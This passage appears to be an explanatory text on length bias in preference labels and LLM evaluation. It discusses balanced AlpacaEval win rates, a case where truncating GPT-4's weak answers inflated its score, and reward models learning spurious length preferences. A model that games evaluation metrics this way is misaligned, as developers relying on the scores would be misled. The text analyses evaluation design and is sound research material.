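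Balancing also assumes that the longer answer is better exactly half the time. If it is better in 55 of every 100 comparisons and annotators choose it in 60, balancing lowers the figure to 50, which replaces a bias toward longer answers with an equally large bias against them.

Dubois and colleagues also considered a balanced version of AlpacaEval, which averages the chatbot's win rate on requests where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on requests where it wrote less. A chatbot that wrote longer answers to only 5 of the 805 requests would get half its score from those 5. Truncating GPT-4's weak answers raised its score by 41 points on this version and by 8.5 on the adjusted one.

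A developer could go further and show annotators only pairs of nearly equal length. Length would then have little influence on their choices, but the labels would also contain almost no information about how long an answer should be. A reward model trained on them might still favor long answers, for example because words common in good explanations are also more common in long answers. To teach it when extra length is worthwhile, the developer would need some pairs of unequal length, labeled by annotators who had checked what the extra words added.
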